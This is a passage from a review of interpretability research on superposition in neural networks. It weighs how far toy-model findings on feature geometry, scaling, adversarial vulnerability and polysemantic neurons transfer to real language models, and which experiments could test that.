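Neither proof shows which solution training will find. Training with the fourth-power loss showed that the 50-neuron network can hold a shared code, but training with squared error produces a different solution, which has a lower squared error. The trained code resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, but their theorem does not cover this network, which computes ReLUs of graded inputs rather than ANDs.

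Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable. For any pair of features, some neurons have weights of the same sign for both, and others have weights of opposite signs. On average, the two groups respond equally unless both features are present, in which case the first group responds more strongly. Subtracting the second group's activity from the first's therefore gives an estimate of the AND.

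Nobody trained this layer to compute ANDs, and no later layer uses them. A probe that detects "French and about music" in a language model may therefore have found something an untrained layer would also provide. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why researchers can read arbitrary XORs, which are true when exactly one of two properties is present, from language models. They urge similar caution about the features that sparse autoencoders find, which researchers also compare with random controls.

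Only an intervention can provide evidence that a network uses a code. In the transplant test, moving the activity to another feature's neurons changed the output as predicted, which is evidence that the network uses the shared code. The test was simple because the output weights act directly on the code. In a deeper network, researchers would also have to follow the change through the later layers.

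### Checks to make before asking about transfer

This case suggests five checks for a toy result, none of which requires any knowledge of a production model:

- **Write out the target for the trained weights.** Any fixed part of the network can change what the rest has to compute, as the random embedding did.
- **Find the best score possible without the claimed mechanism.** This should use the same target and more than one measure of error, and it should allow for simple tricks. With dense inputs, for example, Bhagat and colleagues found that networks beat the usual baseline by adding a constant to the outputs they otherwise ignored.
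- **Remove the suspected cause and train again.** Several random starts are needed to separate a real effect from luck.
- **Make the same measurements on an untrained network.** A score that random weights can match is not evidence of anything learned.
- **Test the proposed mechanism directly.** Researchers can predict the effect of an intervention, and they can rebuild the network from their description to see how much performance it loses.

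The last check also makes a toy network more useful for testing other methods. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test methods that decompose weights on their network, where the answer is known. Braun and colleagues built the original network for the same purpose.

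## Do the features of real networks meet the toy assumptions?

Researchers can understand a toy network and still learn little about production models if its features are unlike real ones. The basic toy model makes five assumptions: features fire independently, all features are equally sparse, each feature has a single direction, each feature belongs to one layer, and the network is trained only to reconstruct the features. There is now evidence against each assumption, though most experiments change only one or two at a time.

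### A toy network trained on real text

The first two assumptions concern the feature law, which nobody can measure directly in a language model. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used words as features instead, since words can be counted. Their setting, Bag-of-Words Superposition, works as follows:

1. List the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions.
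2. Divide the text into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs.
3. Turn each block into a list of 10,000 numbers, with a 1 for every word that appears in it and a 0 for every word that does not.
4. Train the ReLU network of Elhage and colleagues to compress and rebuild about 1.6 million of these lists.

The experimenters still know every feature, but real text now determines how often each one fires and which ones fire together. Neither toy assumption holds, because a few words are very common and most are rare, and January appears with February or December more often than with August.

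### Why correlated features may point the same way

A network with two features and one hidden number shows why this matters. Each feature is either 0 or 1. The network can give the two features opposite directions, with weights +1 and −1, or the same direction, with both weights about 0.71. It can also store only the first feature. The table gives the expected squared error of each code, without a bias, for three invented feature laws:

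- Independent: each feature fires on 5% of inputs, so both fire on 0.25%.
- Usually together: each fires on 5% of inputs, and both fire on 4%.
- Nested: the first fires on 5% of inputs, and the second fires on 1%, but only when the first does.

| Code | Independent | Usually together | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Same direction | 0.0475 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
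| First feature only | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Representing two features as opposite directions is the best of the three codes when the features are independent, but it becomes the worst when they usually fire together, because they usually cancel.

When two features share a direction, the reading for each is the average of their two values. If both fire, each feature contributes 0.5 to its own reading and interference from the other adds 0.5, so both readings are correct. If only one fires, both readings are 0.5, whichever feature it was. For two equally frequent features, the shared direction has the lower error when more than a third of one feature's appearances coincide with the other's.

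The nested case is a simple hierarchy, such as a text about astronomy always being about science too. The best of the three codes drops the narrower feature because it is rare and the broader feature always fires with it.

Elhage and colleagues had already found much of this in 2022. Their networks stored correlated features at right angles when they had room. With less room, they placed correlated features side by side, and with less still, they merged each pair into a single direction that represented the pair's average. In one experiment, six features formed three pairs, and the two features in each pair always fired together, but with unrelated strengths. When the features were very sparse, the network arranged all six in a hexagon, with paired features next to each other. As the features became denser, the pairs merged one after another, until the network did the same thing as principal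 component analysis. Features that never fired together tended to end up in opposite directions.

### Helpful interference

Prieto and colleagues extended this from pairs to thousands of features. In the toy network, the reading for feature i is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the feature's own contribution, and the sum is the interference. When features are sparse and unrelated, the interference is noise that the ReLU and bias can remove.

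If the features are so strongly correlated that their values vary along only m independent directions, where m is the number of hidden units, a linear network can reconstruct every feature exactly. Measured from its average, each feature contributes a share ‖Wᵢ‖² of its own reconstructed value, and interference from the other features supplies the remainder. Real text only partly approaches this condition, so some interference helps, and the ReLU still has to remove the rest.

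Weight decay, a common training rule that keeps weights small, is one of two conditions that favour the helpful kind. Filtering out noise requires a direction of length about 1 for every stored feature, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. Using the shared directions requires a total of only m, the number of hidden units. With 10,000 features and 1,000 hidden units, that is a tenth as much.

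The other condition is a narrow layer. Prieto and colleagues generated 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six hidden units, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network does. With six or more, it arranged them in opposite pairs instead, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension.

### Clusters, circles and "Beatles"

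In the network trained on Wikipedia text, directions for related words formed clusters for categories such as verbs, names and sports. The science cluster contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were distinct with 200 hidden units and weaker with 800, but weight decay restored them at 800.

The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. Principal component analysis of the word counts alone gives the same circle, so the circle was already in the text. A decoder without a ReLU recovered the months, accounting for 98% of their variance (R² = 0.98), even though no month was at right angles to all the others.

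The word "Beatles" shows both kinds of interference. When the input is "Beatles" alone, the network's output for that word is close to zero. In real passages, related words such as the band members' surnames raise the output, and in 81% of the passages that contain "Beatles", the result is better than for the word alone. When the related words appear without "Beatles", the ReLU and the negative bias keep the output low.

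The two mechanisms suit words of different frequencies. In a network with 800 hidden units, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if the decoder scored at least 0.5.

A network can place a word sensibly among related words without storing it well. Even words with an R² below 0.3 formed meaningful clusters. The network had placed them by what they shared with other words, but kept too little information to recover them individually. A researcher who found such a cluster in a language model could easily overestimate how much the model represents.

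These results show how a realistic feature distribution affects the original toy network, but a language model's features are probably not single words, and the training task was still reconstruction. Prieto and colleagues also found the same clusters and month circle in a small transformer, the type of network used for language models. But they trained it to report which words had already appeared in a text, which is close to reconstruction, rather than to predict the next word.

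### Changing the task

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, kept the features independent and changed the task. Their network has to compute one number, the weighted sum of the squares of all the features, Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. It has fewer neurons than features, and each neuron squares a weighted sum of its inputs. If every feature has mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss with the best bias is

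(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here k is a feature's kurtosis, the average fourth power of its value. It is high for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. The first sum falls as the network represents the features more accurately, and the second is the penalty for interference. A high k therefore makes it worthwhile to represent more features despite the interference.

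In this model, if k is 3 or less, the best network gives each feature either a whole dimension or nothing. If k is above 3, features of similar importance can share dimensions. Sparsity raises k. For a feature that fires with probability p and then takes a random value between −a and a, k is 9/(5p), so sharing becomes possible once p falls below 0.6. At p = 0.05, k is 36, and features can share dimensions as long as none is more than 17.5 times as important as another.

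Features that share dimensions form one large block, where each feature overlaps with many others, instead of the many small shapes in the original toy model. Pairs of features pointing in opposite directions have no special advantage, because the loss squares every overlap and so treats positive and negative overlaps alike.

Scherlis and colleagues attribute the difference to the losses used. In a single block, the network can divide its dimensions among the features in any proportion, but the length of each feature's direction then depends on its share, a relationship their loss favours anyway. Small blocks allow lengths to vary more freely, which seems to help with reconstruction. Block size matters for interpreting neurons because every neuron in a large block mixes many features, while small blocks allow a choice of axes along which each neuron mixes only a few.

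The task seems to matter more than the activation function. When Scherlis and colleagues replaced squaring with a ReLU or a GELU, a smoother function common in language models, their network still switched abruptly between dropping a feature and fully representing it at mild sparsity, and its features still shared dimensions at high sparsity. The reconstruction network often stayed close to half a dimension per feature, the value when two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, but theirs did not.

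### Days and months in a circle

The third toy assumption is that each feature has a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for exceptions, which they call irreducible multidimensional features. A feature is reducible if rotating and shifting its values can split it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. For example, a place's latitude and longitude might be independent enough to count as two features, and dog breeds might be alternatives that never occur together.

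To find irreducible features, researchers grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, days of the week and months each lay in order around a circle. Years of the twentieth century also did in GPT-2.

They then tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B can often answer questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Moving the activation to another day's position on the circle, and replacing the rest of the activation with an average, changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly, so having a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

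Engels and colleagues found few such features that they could interpret. They could not say whether this was because the features are rare, their method missed them, or most have more than two dimensions.

### The reply: one-dimensional features can form a circle

Prieto and colleagues argue that these circles do not refute the single-direction assumption. In their network, each month is a yes-or-no feature with its own direction, and the circle appears because the network compresses these twelve correlated features.

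Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived such shapes mathematically in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They assumed that how often two months occur together, relative to how common each is, depends only on the time between them. Each row of the co-occurrence table then has the same pattern as the row above, shifted by one place. The principal components of such a table are sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair forms a circle, and faster waves add ripples. The predicted shapes closely matched those in word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) and in large language models.

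The circle also survived in word embeddings after every sentence that mentioned two months was removed. Many other words vary with the season, so they still carry information about the time of year. A network can therefore learn the circle from shared context even if the months never appear together.

Later tests of the weekday circle also fit the reply. If the circle were a single continuous feature, points between Monday and Tuesday should be meaningful. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies nearer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts, but for clock times they were at most about 6 degrees, compared with at least 44 degrees between neighbouring days. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

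They also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move outside the circle's plane shifted the prediction by more than an hour. In ordinary web text, activations formed seven clusters once the researchers subtracted the effect each context had on all seven days. Seven correlated one-dimensional features would produce that pattern, so the weekday circle is weak evidence for a truly two-dimensional feature.

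Even a model that answers such questions well may not do the arithmetic on the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B works out six months after August by ordinary addition, 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 to February. This is compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, because the model may get the starting month from the circle and do the addition elsewhere.

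### A curve that is harder to explain away

Correlations between words do not explain every curved representation. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add whole numbers modulo 113, on data in which every pair of numbers occurred equally often. The network still formed circles, because it represented the sines and cosines it needed for the calculation. Prieto and colleagues call these sines and cosines value-coding features because the position along a direction gives a quantity, whereas a presence-coding feature only indicates whether something is there.

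They found the same in a network that learned to predict the compass direction from one American city to another. It represented each city's coordinates along particular directions, and plotting the cities along these coordinate directions produced a map. The network was 93% accurate with only the coordinate directions kept and 22% accurate with them removed. Prieto and colleagues accept that such features may be exceptions to strict linearity. Doubling the strength of "French" could mean "more strongly French", but doubling a cosine gives either the cosine of a different angle or a value that no cosine can have.

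Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a curved representation of a quantity in a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In text with fixed-width lines, the model has to count the characters since the last line break to predict the next one. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variation takes six dimensions, although a linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, which seems to suggest a single direction. Replacing the activation's position within those six dimensions with that of a different count changed where the model broke the line.

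With 150 perpendicular directions, the model could keep every count separate, but this would take up 150 dimensions. A single direction would take up only one, but neighbouring counts would be hard to distinguish. The curve is a compromise that uses few dimensions and keeps distant counts apart. Neighbouring counts still overlap, but confusing 41 characters with 42 usually does little harm.

Ten sparse latents also describe the curve quite well. Each responds to a range of counts, and two or three are active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues treat the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. The latents could make the representation look like ten separate features, although the model tracks one quantity. The count is also active almost all the time in this kind of text, so it is not sparse. Gurnee and colleagues note that this makes it less suited to sharing dimensions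 with other features.

### Features that span layers

The character count also conflicts with the toy assumption that a feature belongs to one layer. No single attention head's output varies enough to produce the whole curve. Many heads each add a piece, and other heads then rotate the curve to compare the count with the line width. The toy network has only one compression step, so it cannot represent this division of work.

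The weekday circle shows that the choice of layer can change a conclusion. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the circle at layer 28, close to the output, the model's predictions changed fairly smoothly. At layer 2, the same movement changed them little near each day and abruptly between days. Anyone who looked only at layer 28 might have concluded that the circle was continuous.

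### Which toy conclusions survive

Of the toy results, the sharing of dimensions under sparsity holds up best when the assumptions change. It occurs with the word frequencies and correlations of real text, and in the quadratic model once kurtosis exceeds 3. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) also proved that on the order of k² log n dimensions are enough for a linear readout to recover every one of n features to within a fixed error, if at most k are active at once. The guarantee covers every combination of k active features, so it holds however the features are correlated. The theorem shows that a layer can store many more features than it has dimensions, but not that training will make it do so. When trained with squared error, for example, the 50-neuron network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ignored half of its inputs.

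The claim that superposition requires a ReLU holds only for features that are not strongly correlated. In the 12-feature experiment, even the linear network arranged all 12 features in a circle with far fewer than 12 hidden units, because the features were partly redundant. A layer with more features than dimensions can therefore hold either many unrelated facts or a few underlying facts represented by many features. Counting features in a language model would not distinguish the two.

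Pentagons and opposite pairs change into clusters, circles or one large block when the correlations, the weight decay or the task changes. Unequal feature frequencies alone distort these shapes. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature in a pentagon fire more often, the others moved away from it. When they made it rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs.

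Feature directions do not even have to be nearly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues show that two features can have similar directions and still be easy to read separately, provided that the readout for each is nearly perpendicular to the other's direction. The basic toy network cannot do this because it uses the same weights to write and to read. A small angle between two feature directions in a language model is therefore not enough to show that they interfere.

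The assumption that interference is pure noise also fails in real networks, and this affects how researchers should measure it. A model may seem to barely represent a property when tested on it in isolation, as with "Beatles", even if it represents the property well in its usual context. If the reading for one property rises when a related one is present, the rise may be an error or part of how the model represents both. To tell which, researchers would have to check whether the rise makes the reading more accurate on ordinary text.

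## Does a matching pattern show the same cause?

A toy network with unrealistic features can still predict a pattern that researchers later find in a larger network. As in the Bayesian model of analogue experiments, this match is stronger evidence of a shared cause when the pattern would be unlikely if the larger network worked differently. If several causes would produce the same pattern, the match does not show which one is at work in the larger network.

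### Loss that falls as one over width

The loss of language models falls roughly as a power law in their width. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) derived such a law from the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. They gave the features unequal frequencies and used weight decay to control how many features the network stores. In their main experiments, the feature ranked i by frequency fires with probability proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α makes the frequencies more uneven.

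With weak superposition, the network stores about one feature per dimension and ignores the rest. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features, which falls as 1/m^(α−1) when α is above 1. With strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes from interference:

1. Among ν directions of length 1 in m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by √((ν − m)/(m(ν − 1))) or more.
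2. If ν is much larger than m, this minimum is close to 1/√m.
3. The squared error depends on the square of the overlap, so it is proportional to 1/m.

In the toy networks with strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for many frequency distributions. When the frequencies were very uneven, with α above about 1.5, the exponent rose to roughly 2(α − 1).

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and measured only the output layer, which has one direction per token. The average squared overlap between these directions was roughly proportional to 1/m. They fitted the loss as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m^a, and found a = 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results for the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Token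 frequencies have an α close to 1, and with that α the loss would fall much more slowly under weak superposition. The data therefore clearly fit the toy model's strong superposition regime better than its weak one.

This evidence does less to rule out explanations from outside the toy model. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the overlaps in the output layer do not show that training arranged the directions. An earlier toy model also gives a loss proportional to 1/m, but without any superposition. Many parameters in that model perform the same task with independent noise, and a wider network averages out more of the noise. Liu and colleagues think that this model applies mainly to networks with more parameters than their task needs.

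The wider models in these families also tend to have more layers, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of width. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits width, depth and training time separately, and reports that the Pythia losses are consistent with one term proportional to 1/width and another proportional to 1/depth. The separate fit strengthens the evidence that loss falls as 1/width. But adding layers does not reduce overlap by giving directions more dimensions, so a loss that falls as one over some quantity need not come from overlap.

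A better test would use a case where the explanations predict different exponents. At α = 2, strong superposition predicts an exponent of about 2, while weak superposition and noise averaging both predict 1. Researchers could train language models of several widths on artificial text whose token frequencies decay with α = 2, and measure how quickly the loss falls as width increases.

### Weights that serve no purpose

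When features in two layers are in superposition, the weights that connect one pair of features also connect other pairs whose directions overlap with theirs. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies these unintended connections, called interference weights, to explain patterns from *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study of a one-layer language model. That study used a sparse autoencoder to estimate the model's features and calculated how strongly each feature promotes each possible next token.

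Olah and colleagues trained the original toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and treated the entries of WᵀW as weights from features to outputs. To find the useful weights, they measured how much deleting each one raised the loss. A histogram of the weights resembled the one for the language model's Hebrew feature. They then trained a second toy network from a different random start and plotted its weights against those of the first. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Two language models had shown a similar pattern.

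However, Olah and colleagues chose some settings because they improved the match. For example, they stopped training early because the unfinished network looked more like the language model. Even then, the network did not reproduce the language model's feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. Some of that feature's useful weights are no larger than its interference weights, so the two are hard to separate.

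To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues built another toy network with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task. They had trouble finding suitable settings, and the full set of patterns did not last when they trained the network to completion. If researchers adjust a model until it resembles their data, the resemblance is weak evidence that the same mechanism produced both. They describe the note as very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in all its claims.

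Errors in the sparse autoencoder could produce similar patterns, because they too might create small, useless weights that differ between training runs. Changing the layer's width, m, could help separate the two causes. Typical overlaps shrink as 1/√m, so interference weights should be smaller in a wider layer, but there is no general reason for the autoencoder's errors to shrink at the same rate.

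### Adversarial examples

Elhage and colleagues suggested that interference could also explain adversarial examples. In a toy network without superposition, the row of WᵀW for the first feature is (1, 0, 0, …), so no other feature affects the reading of that feature. With superposition, the row is more like (1, ε, −ε, …), and an attacker can change the reading by adding a little of many other features.

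If all the directions have length 1 and are spread evenly, the squared length of this row equals the number of features per dimension. Ignoring the ReLU, an attack of fixed size can therefore cause five times as much squared error in a network with 100 features in 20 dimensions as in one with 20 features in 20 dimensions. In the trained toy networks, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues still hesitated to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition, because there are convincing explanations that don't involve it.

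Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea with better controls. Their toy network receives evidence for several classes and has to choose the class with the most. They know the correct answer for every input, so they can check that an attack changes the network's answer without changing the correct one. They found that:

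- with one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack;
- with a fixed number of dimensions, adding classes made the network easier to attack;
- when they kept one class's direction at right angles to the others, attacks between the other classes left its inputs alone.

These controls are stronger evidence than the close match between the attacks and the theoretically best attack (cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). In a linear network like this one, the best attack follows the direction in which the difference between two class scores rises fastest, and the attack method searches for that direction whether or not the network uses superposition.

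Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, which are image classifiers built much like language models, and put a narrow layer before the final classification. When an attack makes the classifier label a truck as a car, it also changes the scores for other classes, such as horse and ship. If interference shapes the attack, the overlaps between class directions should predict these side effects. On a dataset with ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten.

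The correlation is an average over successful attacks, so attacks in the ten-dimensional version must also have succeeded. Overlap between classes explained little about how those attacks worked, so something else must have contributed to the network's vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

### Two measurements that disagree

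If superposition makes ordinary networks vulnerable to attacks, training them to resist attacks should reduce it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis found this reduction in toy networks, then looked for it in ResNet18, an image classifier. They could not change or directly measure superposition in ResNet18, so they used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a stand-in. With the same number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant networks more accurately. One type of attack raised the average number of active latents in the last stage from 126 to 351, but a simpler attack hardly changed it.

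Gorton and Lewis could not think of anything except reduced superposition that would lower the reconstruction error. But activations that vary mainly along a few dimensions are also easier to reconstruct, and training against attacks might make activations vary in this way.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained a different result by estimating the number of features. They calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activity and combine the shares into an effective number of features:

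F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four equally active latents count as 4. If one latent has 97% of the activity and the other three have 1% each, the four count as about 1.2. In toy networks, this estimate of superposition correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the weights.

In image classifiers, training against attacks sometimes raised F, although the toy result had suggested that F would fall everywhere. F rose to as much as twice its original value in networks with two classes and fell by up to 60% in networks with ten. It was more likely to rise in wider networks. In a ResNet-18 trained on small images, F fell by up to half in the early layers but rose up to fourfold in the later ones.

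The two studies used different images and measured different things, so they do not directly contradict each other. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations more accurately even if it spreads activity over more latents. Both measures also depend on how well the autoencoder recovers the features. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F only to compare networks, not as a true count.

One possible explanation is that attack-resistant networks store more features but arrange them in ways that are harder to exploit. Gorton and Lewis found some support for this in toy networks, which were often more resistant after training against attacks than expected from their amount of superposition. But if superposition could rise or fall as resistance improves, neither change would be much evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability. Researchers would have to specify which arrangements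 are vulnerable and measure them.

### Errors in combining concepts

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a prediction about language models that is closer to the toy mechanism. If interference makes two features hard to read together, a model should make more mistakes when combining concepts whose directions overlap. They first tested this on small transformers that turn commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Commands whose concepts overlapped more were harder for every network whose accuracy was not close to 0% or 100%.

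They then used questions with two steps, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, and kept only those whose steps the model could answer separately. They calculated the overlap from the activations for the separate questions and used it to predict which combined questions the model would get wrong. In Llama-3.2-3B, groups of questions with more overlap had lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.855 across groups. The outcome of a single question is harder to predict. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model showed similar relationships.

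The method also predicted which facts models would fail to recall in other languages. It compared the activation for a fact in English with directions prominent in texts in the target language. The predictions beat the baseline for every language and model except Chinese in Qwen. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen may store facts directly in Chinese because its training included a lot of Chinese text, so it may not need to combine an English-like fact with a language.

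These predictions are impressive because they don't require running the combined questions. But the overlaps are between activations, and an activation usually contains many features. Suppose two activations each contain three equally strong features, one of which they share, and all the features are at right angles to each other. The activations' cosine similarity is 1/3, although no feature interferes with any other. The predictions may therefore work because similar concepts are easy to confuse, for whatever reason.

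Poor training could also explain the correlation. If a subject is rare in the training data, a model may represent it less distinctly and also answer questions about it less accurately. Lu and colleagues checked for effects of training frequency and command length in the small transformers, but it is much harder to control for training data in large language models. Their measure also uses absolute values, so it counts all overlap as harmful, even though interference between related words can make a reading more accurate.

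### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

Polysemantic neurons, which superposition was meant to explain, have the most rival explanations. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 that responds to both lipstick and wild boars. It attributes such neurons to the choice of axes, as in the example of the two features rotated by 45 degrees, which share neurons but do not interfere.

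Chance at the start of training can also produce polysemantic neurons, as Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed with a toy network that had at least as many neurons as features. They call this incidental polysemanticity, and it works as follows:

1. Before training, each feature happens to have its strongest connection to one of the m neurons. For any two features, the chance that this is the same neuron is 1/m.
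2. A penalty on hidden activity favours large connections over small ones, so each feature ends up on a single neuron, usually the one where it started strongest.
3. In about half of the collisions, the two features have opposite signs. The readout can still distinguish them, so nothing in training separates them.

With n features, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so about n²/(4m) neurons in a layer of m end up with two features. For 256 features, this gives 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Simulations agreed fairly well with the formula, but they never had two features active together, so sharing a neuron did not increase the loss. If features sometimes fired together, sharing could increase the loss, and training might then produce fewer shared neurons.

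In language models, some apparently polysemantic neurons may only be responding to a word with several meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared how much neurons' responses overlap for the same word with different meanings, such as the two senses of "bank", and for different words with the same meaning. The same word consistently produced more overlap in models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. A standard measure would count a neuron that responds to both senses of "bank" as evidence of superposition, although the neuron may only be detecting the word.

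Polysemanticity and superposition can change in opposite directions when a network is trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Earlier work found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because the network stores features redundantly across several neurons. Bereska and colleagues expected their measure of superposition to rise as well, but the effective number of features fell by up to half. They suggest that redundant storage leaves room for fewer features.

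These explanations make different predictions:

| Cause | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Superposition | A decoder recovers more independent features than the layer has dimensions |
| Features between the axes | A single rotation gives every feature its own axis |
| Chance at the start of training | Neurons still share features in layers with room to spare, and the number of shared neurons falls as 1/m |
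| A shared word | The neuron stops responding to one of the meanings when a synonym replaces the word |
| Dropout | The network becomes less polysemantic when researchers train it without dropout |

More than one cause may operate in the same network. Because of these alternative causes, Shi and colleagues define superposition by feature directions rather than by neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* says that many researchers and grantmakers still treat superposition and neuron polysemanticity as the same thing, and that this leads to confused research proposals.

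### An experiment that would separate cause from appearance

*Case Study*, an unsigned assessment of the superposition hypothesis, considers it validated in toy models but not in real ones. It points out that a sparse autoencoder may find more features than there are neurons because of superposition, redundant storage or an unnecessarily large autoencoder. It also notes that nobody has systematically measured how progressively strengthening one feature in a real model affects others.

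Such measurements would show whether interference occurs. To test whether it causes errors, researchers would need to change the overlap while keeping the data, width and task the same. For example, they could train two copies of a small language model on the same text and penalise overlap between different pairs of named concepts in each. If interference causes errors, each copy should make fewer mistakes than the other when combining the concepts whose overlap was penalised in it, and the improvement should be greatest where overlap fell most. If overlap is only a sign that two concepts are similar or poorly learned, reducing it should help little.

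Stevinson and colleagues ran a toy version of this test, with one class at right angles to the others. Repeating it in an ordinary image classifier would show how much of the classifier's vulnerability comes from overlap between classes. Errors caused by features in earlier layers would be harder to study, because researchers would first have to find those features.

### How the three views judge these cases

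The philosophers behind the three views did not discuss these studies, so these judgements extend their accounts. Supporters of transfer by shared structure would probably value the scaling result most, because the lower limit on overlap is a fact of geometry and the toy networks followed the 1/m law under many feature frequencies, as a universality argument requires. But the argument is incomplete, because Liu and colleagues produced strong superposition in the toy network with a rule that pushes directions towards length 1. Language models seem to reach it without that rule, and Liu and colleagues did not study why.

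Sceptics would accept the exponent as a fact about language models but would not accept that superposition has been shown to cause it. They would object most to the stand-ins for unknown features, because treating tokens as features, or an autoencoder's error as a measure of superposition, assumes part of what is in dispute. They would have fewer objections to the vision transformer experiment, because the classes are known and researchers can read each class's direction from the weights. That experiment was an ordinary experiment on its target rather than an analogue experiment, by Crowther and colleagues' definition.

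The vision transformers are also the best case for someone using Steel's method. Stevinson and colleagues compared both the arrangement of directions and its effect on other classes. Their results indicate that the toy account transfers well to classifiers with a very narrow final layer and poorly to those with a dimension for every class. Lu and colleagues measured the angles and the errors, but not the interference that is supposed to connect them. The scaling study likewise measured overlap and loss, but not what connects them.

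People who hold these views therefore disagree most about scaling. Supporters of transfer could count the exponent as some evidence of superposition in a language model whose inner layers nobody has examined, while sceptics and followers of Steel would want measurements from those layers first.

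## Do methods that work on synthetic features work on language models?

Researchers also test their tools, especially sparse autoencoders, in toy settings before moving on to language models, because they can check the results against known features. Results in toy settings and language models have differed since the first attempts.

### An early mismatch

In 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture published an interim report on whether sparse autoencoders can recover known features. They used 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space as the features, and made some fire more often than others and their firing correlated. Each synthetic activation was a sum of a few active features. The autoencoder's loss included an L1 penalty proportional to the total activity of its latents.

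With a suitable penalty, the autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely. It still did well when the penalty varied almost tenfold, and when it had up to eight times as many latents as there were features. The researchers were slightly surprised, because they had thought an autoencoder might reconstruct the data well without finding the true features.

They then looked for signs of success that need no list of true features, and found three in the synthetic data:

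- Latents that never fire appear once the autoencoder has too many latents or too high a penalty.
- As the penalty rises, the reconstruction error stays flat for a while and then jumps. The true features are recovered in the flat region.
- Autoencoders of different sizes learn the same directions if they are large enough, because they can be wrong in many ways but right in only one.

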